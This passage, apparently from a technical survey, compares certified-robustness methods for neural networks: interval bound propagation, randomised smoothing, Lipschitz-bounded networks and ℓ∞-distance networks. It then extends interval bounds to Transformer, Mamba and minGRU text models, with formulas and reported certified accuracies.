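De Palma's comparison of published results includes no images larger than 64×64, and Melis and colleagues did not go beyond TinyImageNet. ImageNet classifiers usually take 224×224 crops, which have about 12 times as many pixels as a 64×64 image, so these studies don't show whether interval training would keep useful accuracy on images of that size.

Training time would not rule out larger images. If computation grew in proportion to the number of pixels, De Palma's four-day training run would take about seven weeks on one graphics processor and less on several. The 12 days of verification would become about five months, and probably longer, because a larger network has more undecided ReLUs for the verifier to split. Accuracy is harder to predict. A network for larger images would normally have more layers, and the extra layers would loosen the bounds.

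### Randomised smoothing and Lipschitz bounds

Other certification methods do not pass a box through every layer. They differ from IBP in what they guarantee and in how much computation each certificate takes.

| Method | Measure of distance | Guarantee | Work per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Largest change to any pixel value | Certain | Two passes |
| Randomised smoothing | Usually Euclidean | Holds with high probability | Often thousands of passes |
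| Lipschitz-bounded network | Usually Euclidean | Certain | One pass |
| ℓ∞-distance network | Largest change to any pixel value | Certain | One pass |

Randomised smoothing works with almost any network, as Cullen and colleagues note, because it changes only what happens before the first layer and after the last. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most frequent class. Let p be a lower confidence limit on the probability of that class and q an upper confidence limit on the probability of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same within the Euclidean distance

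r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, r is 0.64. The certificate applies to the majority answer over noisy copies, not to the network's answer on the original image. Since p and q come from random samples, it also has a small chance of being wrong, which the user sets in advance.

Certified accuracies from smoothing are not directly comparable with the ImageNet figures in the earlier table. The corners of an ε-box with d pixel values lie at a Euclidean distance of ε√d from its centre. For a 224×224 colour image, d is 150,528, so a certificate with Euclidean radius r = 0.64 covers a box with a radius of only 0.42 grey levels.

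To cover the whole 1/255 box on such an image, smoothing would need r = 1.52. With σ = 0.5 and q = 1 − p, p must be about 0.9988. Establishing this with 99.9% confidence would take about 5,900 noisy copies even if they all received the same class, though the network could process them in parallel. With σ = 1, p = 0.936 is enough, but the standard deviation of the noise would then equal the full range from black to white, and few networks could still recognise the image.

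A Lipschitz-bounded network limits how quickly its outputs can change as the image changes. If changing an image by a distance d changes each margin by at most Kd, an image whose smallest margin is m keeps its class under any change smaller than m/K. K depends only on the weights, so once the network is trained, certifying an image takes one ordinary forward pass. Cullen and colleagues report that such methods can be ten times as fast as smoothing, but these methods support fewer network designs and often certify smaller distances. According to De Palma, both Lipschitz-based methods and smoothing work best for Euclidean distance.

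ℓ∞-distance networks apply the same idea to the ε-box. Instead of a weighted sum, a unit computes the largest difference between its inputs and a stored set of values, max |z_i − w_i|, plus a constant. If every input changes by at most ε, so does this result. The range therefore never gets wider from one layer to the next, and a margin above 2ε proves that the answer is safe.

SortNet is a more general network with the same limit on how far its outputs can move. It leads on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and De Palma suggests on this basis that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at such radii. But on 64×64 ImageNet at 1/255, SortNet certifies about a third fewer images than CC-Dist.

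### Sequence models

Interval bounds also apply to models that read text. Xu and colleagues trained a small Transformer to judge whether a film review was positive, and IBP certified that 76.6% of its answers were robust to replacing up to six words with synonyms. Its clean accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 82.0% after ordinary training. For long texts, Xie and Alanwar studied models that read one token at a time and update a state of fixed size, so IBP does the same amount of work for each token. In Mamba and minGRU, each step multiplies every number in the state by a factor between 0 and 1 and adds a new term. Once IBP has ranges for these factors and terms, repeating the step adds no further looseness, however long the text is. Layers that rotate the state can make the boxes grow without limit, as in the wrapping effect example, but using disks instead of boxes keeps the error in the radius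 within a factor of π/2. In trained LSTM and GRU networks, the boxes reached their maximum width after a few dozen tokens. On one task, Xie and Alanwar trained small minGRU-type models on a bound that covers a perturbed stretch of text repeated any number of times before the document. These models kept more than 80% clean accuracy in every run, and their certified accuracy was within a few points of their certified accuracy for the document alone. With Mamba, clean accuracy fell below 78% in two of three runs.
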